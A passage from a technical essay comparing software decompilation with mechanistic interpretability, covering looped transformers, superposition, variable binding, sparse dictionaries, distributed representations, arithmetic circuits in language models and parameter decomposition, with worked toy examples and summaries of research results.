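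Researchers have found clearer loops in small models trained on one task. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained three-layer looped transformers to start from an entity and follow a chain of up to 11 relations, as in "the employer of the sister of ...". In one design, the position where the model gives its answer holds the current entity, and each repetition applies the next relation to it. When they replaced that entity with one from another example, the model applied the next relation from the original example to the new entity. They also found a direction in the activations that marks a relation as not yet used. In chains of 19 relations, making the fourteenth look used reduced the accuracy of that step to 9.4%. Adding the direction back raised it to 93.8%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect.

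So this model has something like a loop variable and something like a loop counter, and the following program describes it well:

```
for each relation r:  entity = r(entity)
```

The description holds for chains somewhat longer than those in the training data, but fails for even longer ones. Liang and colleagues found that on 30-token inputs, the model got only 5.5% of the tested later steps right. Replacing the entity's activations with those from a run on a shorter input raised this to 83.6%, which suggests that the stored state had deteriorated.

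A second design passes the entity from one position to the next and advances one or two positions per repetition, so one repetition of the layers doesn't have to equal one step of the task. Liang and colleagues also trained models to repeat s = s·x + 1 on numbers that wrap round at 50, with a new x each time. The first design gave correct answers on long inputs even though most of the early values of s were hard to find inside it. The difference between some values doesn't affect the answer. If x is 10, for example, both s = 1 and s = 6 lead to 11, so a model whose next x is 10 can treat them as the same. *PAR* (2026) instead trains looped models so that every repetition contains a readable intermediate answer.

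### Does a `for` loop describe the model?

For a standard transformer that works in pairs, the loop over moves describes the task but not the model. A better program for up to 100 moves would be:

```
p[t] = move[t]                               at all positions t at once
for k in 0..6:
    p[t] = compose( p[t - 2^k], p[t] )       at all positions t at once
```

Positions before the start count as "no change". This program also has a `for` loop, but it runs seven iterations for any input up to that length, each a round of combining. Even this loop is shorthand, because different layers carry out the rounds with different weights.

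When a compiler has rearranged a sum into pairs, a decompiler may show the original loop instead. Most readers would prefer the loop because it is easier to read, and the compiler has to keep the results the same on every input. Training gives no such guarantee, so a simpler loop may not match a network's outputs on every input.

A correct `for` loop keeps working on longer inputs. The models that Li and colleagues tested were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and then deteriorated sharply. A loop with a 1% chance of error per step and no recovery would instead lose accuracy smoothly as length increased, getting 37% of 100-step sequences completely right.

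The network can also make a kind of error that one couldn't predict from the plain loop. As sequences get longer, models that compute parity separately still get parity right after they stop getting the exact arrangement right. At those lengths, they tend to name a wrong arrangement with the right parity.

The largest difference appears when someone changes a value inside the model. Suppose that a researcher alters the stored result at position 5. In the loop, this is the arrangement after five moves, so every later answer changes. In the program that works in pairs, the result at position 5 after the first round is the combination of moves 4 and 5. The answer at position 7 uses that combination, but the answers at positions 6 and 8 use moves 5 and 6 together instead:

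| Answer after move | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Pairs | changes | same | changes | same |

A trained model wouldn't follow this pattern exactly, since its tree has redundant connections. But anyone who used the loop to plan an intervention would be wrong about which answers would change.

Li and colleagues found that some models used pairing alone while others added a separate parity step, even though the models differed only in the order of their training examples. Two models trained on the same task can therefore need different programs to describe them.

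## Variables in code and in a network's activations

The programs that describe the cup-shuffling and chain-following models use variable names, such as `p[t]` for a combined move and `entity` for the current point in a chain. Olah points out that a statement like `y = x + 5` means nothing until we know what x and y are. Compilation removes the names, so decompilers have to solve the same problem, and their solution gives a definition of "variable" that we can try on a network.

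### Storage places and live ranges

A decompiler begins with places where a program can store a value. Ghidra's *Decompiler Concepts* describes such a place, a varnode, by its address space (memory or registers, for example), its offset within that space and its size in bytes. A place alone doesn't identify a variable, because compilers put several variables in the same place. The following function has four variables and uses two registers, r1 and r2. The columns on the right show what each register holds after the instruction:

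```
source         machine code       r1    r2
                                  x     -
a = x + 1      r2 = r1 + 1        x     a
b = a * a      r2 = r2 * r2       x     b
c = b - x      r1 = r2 - r1       c     -
return c       return r1
```

If x = 3, r2 holds 4 and then 16, and r1 ends up with 13. The variables a and b can share r2 because the program doesn't use a after computing b. A value's live range runs from the instruction that writes it to the last instruction that reads it. During register allocation, the compiler never assigns two values with overlapping live ranges to the same register, so sharing causes no errors on any input. If more values are live than there are registers, the compiler keeps some in memory.

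To recover variables, a decompiler can first give the result of every write a separate name, a form known as static single assignment, and then merge the names that seem to belong together. `sumUp` writes to the slot for `total` once at the start and again in the loop body, and a reader would want one name for both. According to comments in Ghidra's source code, which Code Maven reproduces, Ghidra can merge values if the ranges they cover don't intersect. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since `a` and `b` also meet it, and merging them would give `v = x + 1; v = v * v`, which is correct but harder to follow.

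Decompilers also make the opposite mistake of printing redundant variables. In an example from Hex-Rays, the compiler needed the register rax for a pointer while rax still held the function's result, so it moved the result to another register and later moved it back. The decompiler printed two redundant variables, one for the copied result and one for the copied pointer. A single variable can also be stored in several places at once, as in a Hex-Rays example of a 12-byte structure with its first eight bytes in registers and the other four on the stack.

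A decompiler's variable is one or more storage locations, together with the span of instructions during which the program needs the value stored there. The decompiler angr recovers variables before it infers types and structures the control flow (*VariableRecovery Internals in angr*, 2024).

### Three features in two dimensions

Features in a network can share storage at the same time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this with small networks that had to compress a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then recover it:

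```
h  = W·x
x' = ReLU( Wᵀ·h + b )
```

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The trained networks stored more features than h had dimensions when most features were zero on most inputs. When the features were always active, or the ReLU was missing, the networks stored only as many as would fit at right angles and dropped the least important features.

For three equally important and equally rare features in a plane, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

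```
w1 = (1, 0)     w2 = (-1/2, √3/2)     w3 = (-1/2, -√3/2)
```

Multiplying any of these vectors by itself gives 1, and multiplying it by either of the others gives −1/2. With b = 0 and active features equal to 1, the network computes the following:

| Active features | h | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
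| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If one feature is active, its interference with the other two is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the result is exact. If two are active, the output for each is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, they cancel out, and h is the same as when none are active.

This matters more when features are often active together. If each of three features is active on 2% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active on only about 0.12% of inputs. If each is active on half of the inputs, this rises to 50%.

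Register sharing is safe because the compiler checks the live ranges on every path through the function, so an unusual input can't make a and b collide. The safety of superposition depends on which features tend to occur together in the training data. An input that combines features that almost never occurred together in training can cause wrong readings, even if the network handles each feature perfectly alone. The network also has no spare memory to move a value to when too many features are active.

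### Computing with shared neurons

So far, the network has only returned what it stored. *Toy Models of Superposition* also found small networks that could compute absolute values in superposition. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, give an even simpler case, in which a network has to double each of two features but has only one dimension for both. It can store them in opposite directions:

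```
h  = x1 - x2
k  = 2·h
y1 = ReLU(k)        y2 = ReLU(-k)
```

When at most one feature is active, the single multiplication in the second line computes both `y1 = 2*x1` and `y2 = 2*x2`. A translator that assigns each weight to only one statement would have to choose between them.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a more demanding task. The input has m binary features, at most s of which are 1 at any time. One layer has to compute the AND of every pair, meaning that for each pair, some fixed weighted sum of the neurons must come within a small error ε of the right answer on every permitted input. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, ReLU(a + b − 1), which takes 4,950 neurons for 100 features.

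Their construction gives each neuron a random set of features and makes it respond when at least two of them are active. To read the AND of a and b, one averages all the neurons whose sets contain both. Here is a miniature version:

```
n1 = ReLU(a + b + c - 1)        n3 = ReLU(a + b + e - 1)
n2 = ReLU(a + b + d - 1)        n4 = ReLU(a + b + f - 1)

a AND b  ≈  (n1 + n2 + n3 + n4) / 4
```

If only a and b are active, all four neurons return 1 and the average is correct. If only a and c are active, n1 returns 1 and the others return 0, so the average is 0.25 when it should be 0. Averaging over more neurons makes this error smaller. Reusing neurons reduces the number needed. For example, n1 also helps compute a AND c and b AND c.

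If every input feature has its own coordinate, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m, for fixed s and ε. If the inputs are already in superposition, one layer needs about √m/ε² neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper's abstract gives the larger figure of m^(2/3). In deep circuits, errors would grow from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that reduce them, which makes the width about m^(2/3)·s².

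In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) study the limits of such savings when both inputs and outputs are in superposition. For pairwise ANDs and several related tasks, they prove that computing m′ output features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. They also give a construction that needs about √m′·log m′, close to that minimum. Storing m′ features without computing on them can take as few as log m′ neurons.

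The lower bound comes from counting. Suppose a network design must be able to rearrange 1,000 features into any order, depending on its parameters. Each of the 1000! orders needs different parameters, so the parameters must contain at least log₂(1000!), or about 8,530 bits. For m′ features, the number of bits grows like m′ log m′. A square matrix for n neurons has n² entries, so with a fixed number of bits per entry, n must grow at least like the square root of m′ log m′. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, and Adler and Shavit extend it to networks that sometimes make mistakes.

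A layer of n neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features in tasks of this kind. This can be far more than n, so a list with one statement per neuron would be too short to give each computed feature its own line. The bound also limits the length of a list with one line per computed feature. A layer could store exponentially many features, but the number it computes can't grow much faster than its number of parameters.

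These are results about what networks could do. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the task of Hänni and colleagues, with 100 separately stored inputs, usually three of them active, and different numbers of neurons. The networks learned something else. Almost every weight from an input to a neuron took one of two values, roughly 0.1 or −0.25, so every neuron read every input. For any pair a and b, the neurons then fall into four groups. The table shows what a neuron in each group returns if the other inputs are ignored and the bias is 0.05:

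| a | b | P: both weights 0.1 | Q: 0.1 for a, −0.25 for b | R: −0.25 for a, 0.1 for b | S: both −0.25 | 4(P + S − Q − R) | 20/3·(Q + R − 2S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second-to-last column is a AND b. The last column is the exclusive or (XOR) of a and b, computed from the same neurons with different output weights. The other 98 inputs add noise, which the output weights reduce by averaging over the many neurons in each group.

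Even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give every AND its own neuron, training spread each AND across all of them. Newgas suggests this happened because averaging over more neurons reduces the noise when few inputs are active, and because the training penalised large weights, which favours many small ones. With ten or more active inputs, the networks began to use cruder methods, such as returning 0.4·(a + b).

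This is a toy model, and Newgas doubts that the clean two-valued pattern would appear elsewhere. Evidence from other toy models is mixed. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques, a separate channel for each output, in small networks after ordinary training.

Still, translating neurons one at a time would not reveal the operations that Newgas's trained networks compute. A decompiler can turn `add %eax,-0x8(%ebp)` into `total += i` because the instruction reads and writes particular variables. The corresponding line for one of these neurons would be a sum of 100 inputs inside a ReLU, and it would contribute to all 4,950 answers. Together, the lines would form an exact program, but `a && b` would appear nowhere in it. Finding that operation requires looking at a weighted sum of neurons, and the table shows that a different sum would give another operation.

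### Binding a value to a name

If single neurons are the wrong place to look, a variable might still exist as a small group of directions. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, looked for one by training a transformer to read programs like this shortened example:

```
b = 8
q = b
k = 3
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of z, which is 8. The actual programs had 17 lines, with chains of up to four assignments and other chains as distractions. The model had 12 layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. After training on 450,000 programs, it gave the correct value for more than 99.9% of new ones.

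Wu and colleagues traced the value through the network with activation patching, one token and one layer at a time, using a second run in which the chain started from a different number. In many programs, the value moved along the chain, from the 8 to the b in the second line, then to the q in the fourth line and finally to the query. The third attention head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model represents values similarly at each step.

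They also looked for the directions that hold a variable's value and name. They reduced the residual stream to 256 components, then trained probes to predict the number or the variable name from as few of these as possible. Ten components were enough for the numbers and 26 for the names. Swapping only the ten number components between two programs had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping the name components worked in 87.08%.

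This comes close to a decompiler's definition of a variable. A token position and a few directions specify where the value is stored, much as an address space, an offset and a size specify a varnode. The value must remain available over a range of layers. The swaps show that later layers use the stored value, which a probe alone couldn't show.

But the match is imperfect, because writing to a variable in a compiled program always works, while these swaps failed in about one case in 13 for numbers and one in eight for names. The failure rates don't show whether the probes missed some of the relevant directions or the model sometimes used another method. Midway through training, when its accuracy was 56%, the model relied heavily on guessing the number in the first or second line. The fully trained model certainly had another method for some programs, since it still copied the first line's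 number straight to the end of the program when that was the answer. In chains of four, the patching also failed to trace the value after the second assignment.

The task also made variables easy to store. Each assignment has its own line, so the model can keep different bindings at different token positions instead of fitting them all into one vector. Wu and colleagues think the model tracked only what it needed to answer the query, so the network may not contain a full table of the program's variables.

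Wu and colleagues summarise similar evidence from models trained on ordinary text. Davies and colleagues (*Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, 2023) traced the retrieval of variable values in Meta's LLaMA-13B to nine attention heads and one MLP. Feng and Steinhardt (*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, 2024) found vectors that act as labels. The model attaches the same label to an entity and its attribute, then later uses the label to match them. Feng and Steinhardt could transplant these labels from one task to another, and found them in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested.

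### What sparse dictionaries leave unexplained

Wu and colleagues knew which variables to look for because they had designed the task, but nobody has a list of the variables a network uses on ordinary text. Sparse dictionary learning is an attempt to derive such a list from the activations. It learns a dictionary, which is a long list of directions, so that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates each activation vector. Each direction is a candidate variable, and its weight in the sum is the variable's value. The approximation usually leaves a remainder, and a program written in terms of the dictionary would have no variable for it.

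The dictionaries are already very long and probably incomplete. Adler and Shavit cite a dictionary of about twelve million interpretable features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionary's makers thought they were likely "orders of magnitude short". In July 2025, Olah and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was training dictionaries with tens of millions of features and might eventually need billions. Since the true number of features is unknown, we can't calculate what percentage these dictionaries have recovered.

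A dictionary can also contain features that the network never uses. Hänni and colleagues prove that all pairwise ANDs can be read with little error from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even though the network has not been trained to use them. Finding a direction for "a and b" is therefore weak evidence that the network's algorithm contains that condition. A decompiler can check whether any later instruction in a binary reads a value, but checking whether a network uses a feature takes an intervention like the swaps above.

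Even a perfect dictionary would leave the question of how the features affect one another. In the triangle example, we know all three features and can write down exactly what the network does with them:

```
y1 = ReLU( x1 - x2/2 - x3/2 )
y2 = ReLU( x2 - x1/2 - x3/2 )
y3 = ReLU( x3 - x1/2 - x2/2 )
```

The network's task was only to return its input. The subtractions in this program are a side effect of fitting three directions into a plane, but someone reading it would conclude that each feature is evidence against the other two. Olah and colleagues call the weights behind the subtractions interference weights. The simpler program `y1 = x1; y2 = x2; y3 = x3` shows the task clearly but is wrong whenever two features are active. A decompiler would have to print the subtractions because it has to preserve behaviour on every input.

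Researchers can tell useful weights from interference weights in small networks. Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a network that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, using different random starting weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder example, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not work. The best test is to remove each weight and see whether the network gets worse, but a network with ten million features has 10¹⁴ possible weights to test. Estimates that need less computation looked promising in the toy networks. Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary, and they are not fully convinced that an analysis of a model's safety could ignore the interference.

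### Does shared storage rule out variables?

Superposition invites a quick argument: a variable needs storage of its own, a transformer's features don't have any, so a transformer has no variables.

The first premise is false even for compiled programs. The variables a and b shared r2, and the 12-byte structure was not stored in any single place. Reading a variable must return the value last written to it, and writing to one variable must not change the others. Giving each variable separate storage is a simple way to guarantee this, but variables can also share storage if their live ranges don't overlap.

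The second premise is only partly true, because features share storage only with other features at the same token position. Each position has its own vector, so features at position 3 never share storage with features at position 7. The bindings that Wu and colleagues found use this separation, and the programs that Huang and colleagues extract from transformers have variables for tokens and positions.

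For features in superposition, the requirement about reading and writing is more useful than the one about storage. Suppose that feature 1 in the triangle is active and an experimenter switches on feature 2 by adding w2 to h. The reading for feature 1 drops from 1 to 0.5, so writing to one variable has changed another. If feature 1 had been inactive, the same change would have caused no error. Features in superposition therefore behave like variables as long as few of them are active at the same position. A program that names these features should include that condition, which may not hold when an experimenter adds a strong feature to a vector where many are already active.

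One could reply that a change of basis restores separate storage. The axes of the residual stream have no special meaning, because an invertible matrix can change them without changing the network's behaviour, as with Q and K. So why not choose axes that coincide with the features? This works if there are no more features than dimensions and none of their directions is a combination of the others. With only w1 and w2 in the plane, the overlap is still −1/2, but the two readings r1 and r2, taken before the ReLU, give the exact values:

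```
r1 = x1 - x2/2            x1 = (4·r1 + 2·r2) / 3
r2 = x2 - x1/2            x2 = (2·r1 + 4·r2) / 3
```

Overlap therefore causes problems only when there is a third feature, because a plane has room for only two axes. No later calculation can distinguish "all three active" from "none active", since h is (0, 0) in both cases. A change of basis doesn't help with neurons, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and mixing the neurons before it would change the result.

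A dictionary can do better than a change of basis by assuming that few features are active. When features 1 and 2 are both 1, h equals w1 + w2. Other non-negative combinations, such as 2·w1 + 2·w2 + w3, also give this h, but the one with the fewest features is correct, so a researcher could recover the values 1 and 1 exactly. However, the network's own readout gives 0.5 and 0.5, and its later layers would use those values. A program that assigned 1 to each variable would describe the input correctly but would also need the subtractions to predict what the network does next.

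## Functions in code and mechanisms that run in parallel in a network

A program written as one long list of statements is hard to read, even if its variables are well chosen. Programmers divide the list into functions, so a reader who has understood `sumUp` once doesn't have to reread its loop at every call. A readable program for a network would need similar divisions, so it matters whether the network has parts that a reader could study one at a time.

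### Calls, returns and copied bodies

In a binary, a function is an entry address plus the blocks that control can reach from there before it returns. A call instruction stores the address of the instruction that follows it and then jumps to the entry. The `ret` at the end of `sumUp` fetches the stored address and jumps back to it:

```
call sumUp       store the address of the next line, go to <+0>
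...              ret comes back here
call sumUp       store the address of the next line, go to <+0>
...              this time, ret comes back here
```

The same 45 bytes serve both calls. An ordinary jump couldn't do this, because it keeps no record of where control came from.

Compilers often remove calls by inlining, which means copying the function's body to the place of the call. This saves the jumps and lets the compiler adapt each copy to its surroundings. Here are three calls to the distance function from the section on branches, now named `dist`:

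```
source            after inlining               after simplification
a = dist(p, q)    a = p > q ? p - q : q - p    a = p > q ? p - q : q - p
b = dist(r, 0)    b = r > 0 ? r - 0 : 0 - r    b = r > 0 ? r : -r
c = dist(s, s)    c = s > s ? s - s : s - s    c = 0
```

The first copy is intact, the second has changed, and the third has left no trace.

Abusabha and Hwang describe three ways to restore such calls. DREAM looks for the bodies of known library functions inside larger pieces of code and prints a call in place of each one. FUNCRE uses a trained language model to recognise inlined library functions, but it becomes less accurate when the compiler has inlined several into the same region. ERASE can also restore functions that don't come from a library. It combines a language model with symbolic execution (running code on symbols instead of numbers) to find pieces of code that do the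 same thing, and replaces them with calls to one function. If the program called a function only once, ERASE has no second copy to compare it with.

A standard transformer reuses each MLP at every position, but not in other layers. If it uses the same operation in layers 3 and 9, it has to store the operation twice, with different weights, much like an inlined function body that the compiler has adapted to each place. It also has nothing like a function call, except for expert routing. So we can only ask whether some parts affect the result on certain inputs but not on others.

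Sharkey and colleagues report that neurons and attention heads, the obvious candidates for such parts, often respond to several unrelated things. They conclude that networks don't naturally divide into these units.

### The argument from distributed weights

Philosophers discussed a similar problem long before transformers. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. They took no position on whether memory works this way.

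We ordinarily think of beliefs as separate from one another. Suppose Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and we assume there is a fact about which he used.

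Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network for which this question seems to have no answer. Network A had 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output, and learned to classify 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have legs", as true or false. It also correctly accepted "cats have legs", which was not among the 16. A second network, trained on the same statements plus "fish have eggs", differed from the first in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the added statement.

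Applied to mechanisms instead of beliefs, the argument goes like this:

1. A separate part must be able to play a role in one episode and none in another.
2. In a distributed network, many weights play a role every time, and each weight helps to store many different things.
3. So a distributed network has no separate parts.

Not every weight contributes every time, even in Network A, although people sometimes state the second step that strongly. "Dogs have fur" enters the network as 11000011 00001111, and an input of 0 contributes nothing, whatever its weight. If every input connects to every hidden unit, 32 of the 64 weights in the first layer have no effect on this statement. But those 32 weights don't belong to any other statement in particular, so this doesn't refute the weaker version, which Ramsey and colleagues used.

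### Why shared weights can still contain separate parts

The bigger problem is the move from the second step to the conclusion. The matrix on the left below has four nonzero numbers, and all four take part whenever both inputs are nonzero. It is also the sum of two simpler matrices:

```
[ 4   2 ]     [ 3  3 ]     [ 1  -1 ]
[ 3  -1 ]  =  [ 1  1 ]  +  [ 2  -2 ]

input (1,  1):   (6, 2)  =  (6, 2)  +  (0, 0)
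input (1, -1):   (2, 4)  =  (0, 0)  +  (2, 4)
```

The second matrix contributes nothing to the output on the first input, and the first contributes nothing on the second. So two separate parts can share every weight. Examining the weights one at a time, as in the argument, would never reveal the two parts.

This doesn't show that a given network contains such parts. Any matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. If we split this matrix into its left and right columns, both pieces are active on both inputs. The useful split depends on which inputs occur, so finding it requires both data and weights.

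The first step is also too strict for functions. A program's `main` function runs every time the program does, and it is still a function. The requirement makes more sense for beliefs, because we explain what someone did by saying which of their beliefs they acted on.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, raised a different objection, that Ramsey and colleagues never showed that a representation must be a discrete piece of the network to have effects. The gene for sickle cell anaemia causes the disease, even though the chemical structures that make up the gene may not form a natural unit in biochemistry. Egan also cites a small distributed network by Forster and Saidel in which one can add or delete a single representation. This is a good defence of beliefs, but it is less helpful for writing down a network's program, because a mechanism that nobody can pick out of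 the weights can't be given its own line, even if it exists.

Ramsey and colleagues had considered that their networks might have hidden structure. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across memory, yet someone who knows the system can erase that sentence and leave the rest. They conceded that discovering such an encoding in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to find one. Interpretability researchers have since been looking for something like it in much larger networks.

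### Several ways to add at once

In Clouseau's case, "both" was a possible answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a case of this kind when they traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, made of features that are easier to interpret, and recorded which features influenced which others on this prompt. One path estimated the rough size of the sum. Another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. As a program:

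```
rough  = approximate size of a + b
digit  = last digit of a + b
answer = the number near rough that ends in digit
```

The first two lines run at the same time. Neither returns the sum, but one gives a rough estimate of it and the other gives its last digit, 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the two results together are enough to find the sum. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

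The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in other contexts, including citations where the model had to work out a journal's year from its volume number. This comes closer to a function than anything in Network A, because the same machinery serves many purposes. However, the evidence depends on the replacement model, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that such replacements have a different architecture and can learn structure that the original lacks. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by suppressing features in the original model and checking the effects.

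Earlier work had found many more than two paths. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied open models such as Llama 3 8B and found that about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer were enough for most of their arithmetic. Most of these neurons followed simple rules. For example, a neuron might respond when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raise the scores of the answers in that range. No single rule determines the answer, but their combined effects give the correct answer the highest score. Deleting the neurons whose rules matched a prompt did more damage than deleting the same number of other important neurons.

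Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave a more unified account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three models of between 6 and 8 billion parameters and found that the activations for a number trace a helix, a combination of a straight line and circles on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. On the circle that repeats every 10 steps, each number is 36 degrees further round than the one before, and adding numbers means adding angles:

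```
36:    36 × 36° = 1296°, the same as 216°
59:    59 × 36° = 2124°, the same as 324°
sum:   216° + 324° = 540°, the same as 180°, the angle for 5
```

This account fits the two paths in Haiku quite well, because the period of 10 gives the last digit, while the straight line and the period of 100 give the approximate size. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the account by replacing activations with points on the fitted helix, and the models still got most of their answers right.

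The two accounts of the open models may describe the same neurons. A neuron that follows a simple rule, responding to sums ending in 5, also responds at one angle on the circle. But if the rules are independent, someone could remove the rule for sums ending in 5 and leave other sums largely intact. If the model rotates a circle, distorting that circle should affect sums with every ending. The deletion results somewhat favour separate rules, and the replacement results show that the helix captures much of what the models use. Neither experiment rules out a model that computes angles in some layers and applies many separate rules to them in later ones.

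### When another part takes over

Deleting a part is the natural way to test whether it matters, but other parts can compensate. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads copy the name Mary to the end of the sentence. Removing all three shrank the gap between the model's scores for the two names by only about 5%, because other heads began copying the name instead.

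*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual questions. When one attention layer was removed, a later one made up for part of the loss. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the compensation did not come from training with parts missing.

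If one part adds 5 to the correct answer's score and a backup adds 5 only when the first part is missing, the deletion test gives these results:

| Removed | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| Main part | 5 |
| Backup | 5 |
| Both | 0 |

If either of two parts can do the same job alone, someone who deletes one part at a time would conclude that neither matters. The opposite error can occur when effects cancel. If one part adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing either changes the score, but removing both does not. Detecting both errors requires testing combinations of parts, and n parts have 2ⁿ combinations.

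Ramsey and colleagues describe this kind of backup as normal for beliefs and desires. In their example, Alice goes to the office to talk to her research assistant. She also wants to send some e-mail, and that desire plays no role that day but would have brought her in if the assistant had been away. They thought distributed networks could not support this distinction between an active cause and an idle one. The backup heads in GPT-2 small seem to show the distinction in a trained network, since they do little of the copying until the main heads are removed.

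A network can partly compensate for a removed part without a backup mechanism taking over. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traced some of this compensation to the final layer normalisation. Removing a part can make the residual stream smaller, and the normalisation then scales up everything that remains. This scaling alone could repair up to 30% of the removed part's direct effect.

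### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition is meant to find separate parts that share weights, as in the small matrix example. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), required too much computation for language models, since each part could be as large as the whole network. Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) made the parts smaller. Bushnaq and colleagues developed it further and applied it to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

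They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents. A subcomponent reads the activations along one direction and writes the result along another:

```
W  ≈  u1·v1ᵀ + u2·v2ᵀ + u3·v3ᵀ + ...
```

The sum may have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate mechanisms whose features are in superposition. A second network uses the activations to predict how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training rewards it for marking few subcomponents as important, but the model's output must stay nearly the same when the unimportant ones are switched off, fully or partly, in any combination.

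Bushnaq and colleagues explain the need for "any combination" with a decomposition that has a separate part for every training example. Each part gives the right output for its example but has nothing to do with how the network works. This decomposition passes the test if all the other parts are off, but fails when some of them are on, because they interfere. The older stochastic method tried random combinations. The new one also searches for the most damaging combinations, which should make backups and cancelling parts harder to miss.

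The decomposition found about 10,000 subcomponents in use across the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. On average, 205 of them, or 2.1%, were important for a given token. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use hardly changed, which suggests that the method wasn't just cutting the same mechanisms into smaller pieces. Many subcomponents had recognisable roles. For instance, one responded to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but".

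These results partly contradict the claim that distributed networks have no separate parts. Switching off the unimportant subcomponents raised the model's prediction error (cross-entropy loss) from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. A 20-step search for the most damaging combination changed the output moderately, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities) of 0.83. After 320 steps, the divergence had reached 40, so some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents can wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that these subcomponents are somewhat involved, but expect this to matter only in very rare cases.

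Two of the subcomponents also show that a part can be needed on almost every token. Together they direct attention to recent tokens, and the method marked them as important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Removing the first greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any of the other query subcomponents in that layer changed average attention very little. The two act across several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would show only part of what they do.

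Tests on a single prompt show that results depend heavily on how components are deleted. After `< u , v`, the model gives a closing `>` a probability of 0.547. Removing either of two MLP subcomponents lowers this to 0.158 or 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. Bushnaq and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could still predict the bracket. Fourteen were enough with everything else off, but the same 14 failed completely when a search could switch some of the others back on. Using that stricter test, they found a larger set and removed the outputs of one attention layer from it. The probability stayed near 1 with everything outside the set off, but the same removal in the real model lowered it to 0.015, so switching everything else off had hidden the layer's importance.

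Ramsey and colleagues' test of separateness was whether a person could gain or lose one belief and keep the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues tried something similar by changing what a single subcomponent writes, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked but had some side effects elsewhere, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have subcomponents for them alone, so the experiment shows that some parts can be changed more or less separately, but not that most can.

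Even a perfect set of parts would not be a set of functions, because a reader of a function needs to know what it returns for a given input. Bushnaq and colleagues can trace which subcomponents influenced which others, but nobody could compute the model's output from that record alone. How several subcomponents interact at the same neuron is still largely unexplained. Some subcomponents also seem to do two unrelated jobs, one when their input is positive and one when it is negative.

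### Training with mostly zero weights

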